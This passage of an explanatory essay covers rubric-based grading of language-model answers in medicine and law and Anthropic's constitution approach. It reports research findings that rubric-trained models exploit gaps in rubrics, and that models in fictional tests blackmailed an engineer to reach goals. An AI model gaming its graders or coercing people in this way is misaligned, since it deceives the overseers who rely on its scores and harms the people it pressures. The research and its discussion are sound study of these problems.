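Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because their rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Inclusion accounted for 90.2% of the weight, while only 8.6% depended on an answer being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer can mislead. The criteria from HealthBench's physicians leaned the same way, though less strongly, with 76.1% of the weight on inclusion. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it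 by changing these weights.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a similar trade-off within rubrics. As the total score rose during training, scores for some aspects of quality consistently fell.

These results need some caution because models, not clinicians, did nearly all the judging. The two model judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* preferred the untrained model's medical answers. In science, though, one chose the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%, so at least one was a poor guide to quality. Both judges usually preferred the trained model in dialogue and almost always did in writing, which suggests rubric training does not always make answers worse.

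The main experiments also used models with only 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same growth in grader errors with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. It is still unclear whether this happens with the largest models, which may give better answers but may also be better at finding gaps in a rubric.

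### Errors that leave the score unchanged

A rubric can also miss errors when no model has been trained on it. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took medical answers from o3, an OpenAI model, and had another model insert a single error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed reason to avoid a drug. They then scored both versions with the same rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

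Most often, the original and the flawed version received the same score. Farrow and colleagues measured how reliably the rubrics ranked the original above the flawed version, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. HealthBench scored 0.599, and HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark with only about two criteria per question, was near chance. The rubrics scored the original higher in a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 types of error. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics detected worst, although reviewers agreed strongly that such errors could change a patient's care.

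A rubric's author probably could not have prevented this. A physician can write that an answer should recommend a certain drug, but she cannot list every wrong dose a future answer might give. The experts who wrote exceptions to MYCIN's rules had the same difficulty.

Farrow and colleagues instead checked the claims in each answer against search results. Among 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, this method caught about 78% of the planted errors. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of the flagged claims may have been real mistakes. If most were not, doctors would get many needless warnings, as they already do from drug alerts.

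### Lawyers with and without a rubric

Human experts may also miss differences in quality when they apply a rubric themselves. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to assess work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview. A language model had produced the work, with instructions to make each piece excellent, good or intermediate. For some tasks, the lawyers scored each piece against a rubric written by legal experts, and for others they chose the better of two pieces.

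The lawyers chose the piece meant to be better in 66.9% of pairs, while rubric scores put the pieces in the intended order 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. Choosing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for scoring with the rubric. The gap looked much larger when Yang and colleagues pooled the judgments for each task. The ranking from the lawyers' choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended ranking, compared with 0.150 for the ranking from the rubrics.

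This resembles the soybean and abdominal pain studies, in which experts were better at judging cases than at stating the knowledge needed to judge them. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may recognize persuasive force or good strategy without being able to list in advance what produces it. They also acknowledge that comparing two things may simply be easier than scoring one.

Length complicates the result because the better work was usually longer. The researchers therefore had lawyers judge new pairs in which the worse piece was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the lawyers would have been right about 56% of the time, hardly better than the rubrics. The 56% figure probably understates the lawyers' skill, since longer legal work may be better because it covers more exceptions. The instructions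 to the model also asked for qualities such as nuance and judgment, which the rubrics may not have been designed to measure.

### Where rubrics do well

Rubrics work best when the people who write them know which fact matters. In a separate test by Farrow and colleagues, the most detailed rubrics named specific medical facts, and criteria that checked those facts were twice as likely as others to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Removing those criteria lowered the score for difficult errors from 0.792 to 0.662.

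Clear criteria can also bring graders closer to experts. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes a system that assesses health advice with small yes-or-no questions. Its agreement with six independent experts was 0.876 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.291 for an existing method based on general principles. In *MedRealMM* (2026), three model graders and a panel of physicians applied 1,797 criteria to the same answers and agreed well, although the physicians' scores were about 7 points higher.

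High agreement shows that graders can apply the criteria consistently, which the weak grader in Mahmoud's experiment could not do, but the criteria may still be insufficient. If a rubric has no criterion about dosage, a doctor and a model may agree perfectly that an answer meets every criterion even though it gives the wrong dose.

Small choices of wording also affect scores. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) reports that splitting criteria that combined several requirements changed HealthBench Professional scores by up to 15.9 points on the conversations affected, but the ranking of the six models tested stayed the same. A rubric may therefore be good enough for choosing between models even if its scores are not a sound measure of how safe the answers are.

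### Rules that come with reasons

Some developers also try to give a model the reasons behind its instructions. The main example is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published in January 2026 to describe the values and behavior it wants from its models. The document generally favors good judgment over strict rules and tries to explain the rules it does include. It replaced a list of standalone principles, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*.

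The constitution argues that rules often fail to anticipate every situation, and it compares Claude to senior professionals, whom people trust to use their experience "rather than following rigid checklists". The comparison is with human experts, so the link to Clancey's support knowledge is an inference. It is a fairly close one, because a physician who knows why children should avoid tetracycline can tell when to give it anyway. NEOMYCIN could only display such reasons, whereas a language model can take a written reason into account when it answers.

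Askell and colleagues also warn that training Claude on a bad rule could affect its behavior in situations the rule doesn't cover. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even when this would not help the person, Claude might come to see itself as an entity that cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to, and then behave that way elsewhere. MYCIN did not have this problem, because a bad rule could affect only the conclusions that depended on it.

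The constitution keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. It favors them where mistakes would be very serious, where judgment may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to attempt manipulation.

Evidence that giving reasons helps comes mainly from Anthropic itself. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional situations where they could reach a goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of tests. Training it on examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate dropped to about 3%.

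A different set of examples gave better evidence of generalization. In these, the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, a situation quite unlike the test. They worked as well as examples modeled on the test, with about 1/28 as much text. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5's good test result was a poor proxy for good behavior. Anthropic had trained the model on situations like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

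The experiments compare examples with and without reasons, so they don't test the effect of adding reasons to rules. The better examples also differed in other ways, because the researchers had used extra instructions to produce them. For the advice examples, a final step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution greatly reduced misbehavior, which occurred at a rate of 19% without that step. The quality of the answers may therefore have mattered as much as the explanations in them.

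This kind of training has not solved the problem either. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced one model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, which is still high. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) was still describing harmful behavior it had found in simulations using models from six developers, including its own.

Reasons can become a proxy too. If a grader gives credit for explaining a decision well, training may produce better explanations without better decisions. Kutasov and colleagues recognize a related risk, that a model may recite the constitution perfectly from memory without internalizing it.
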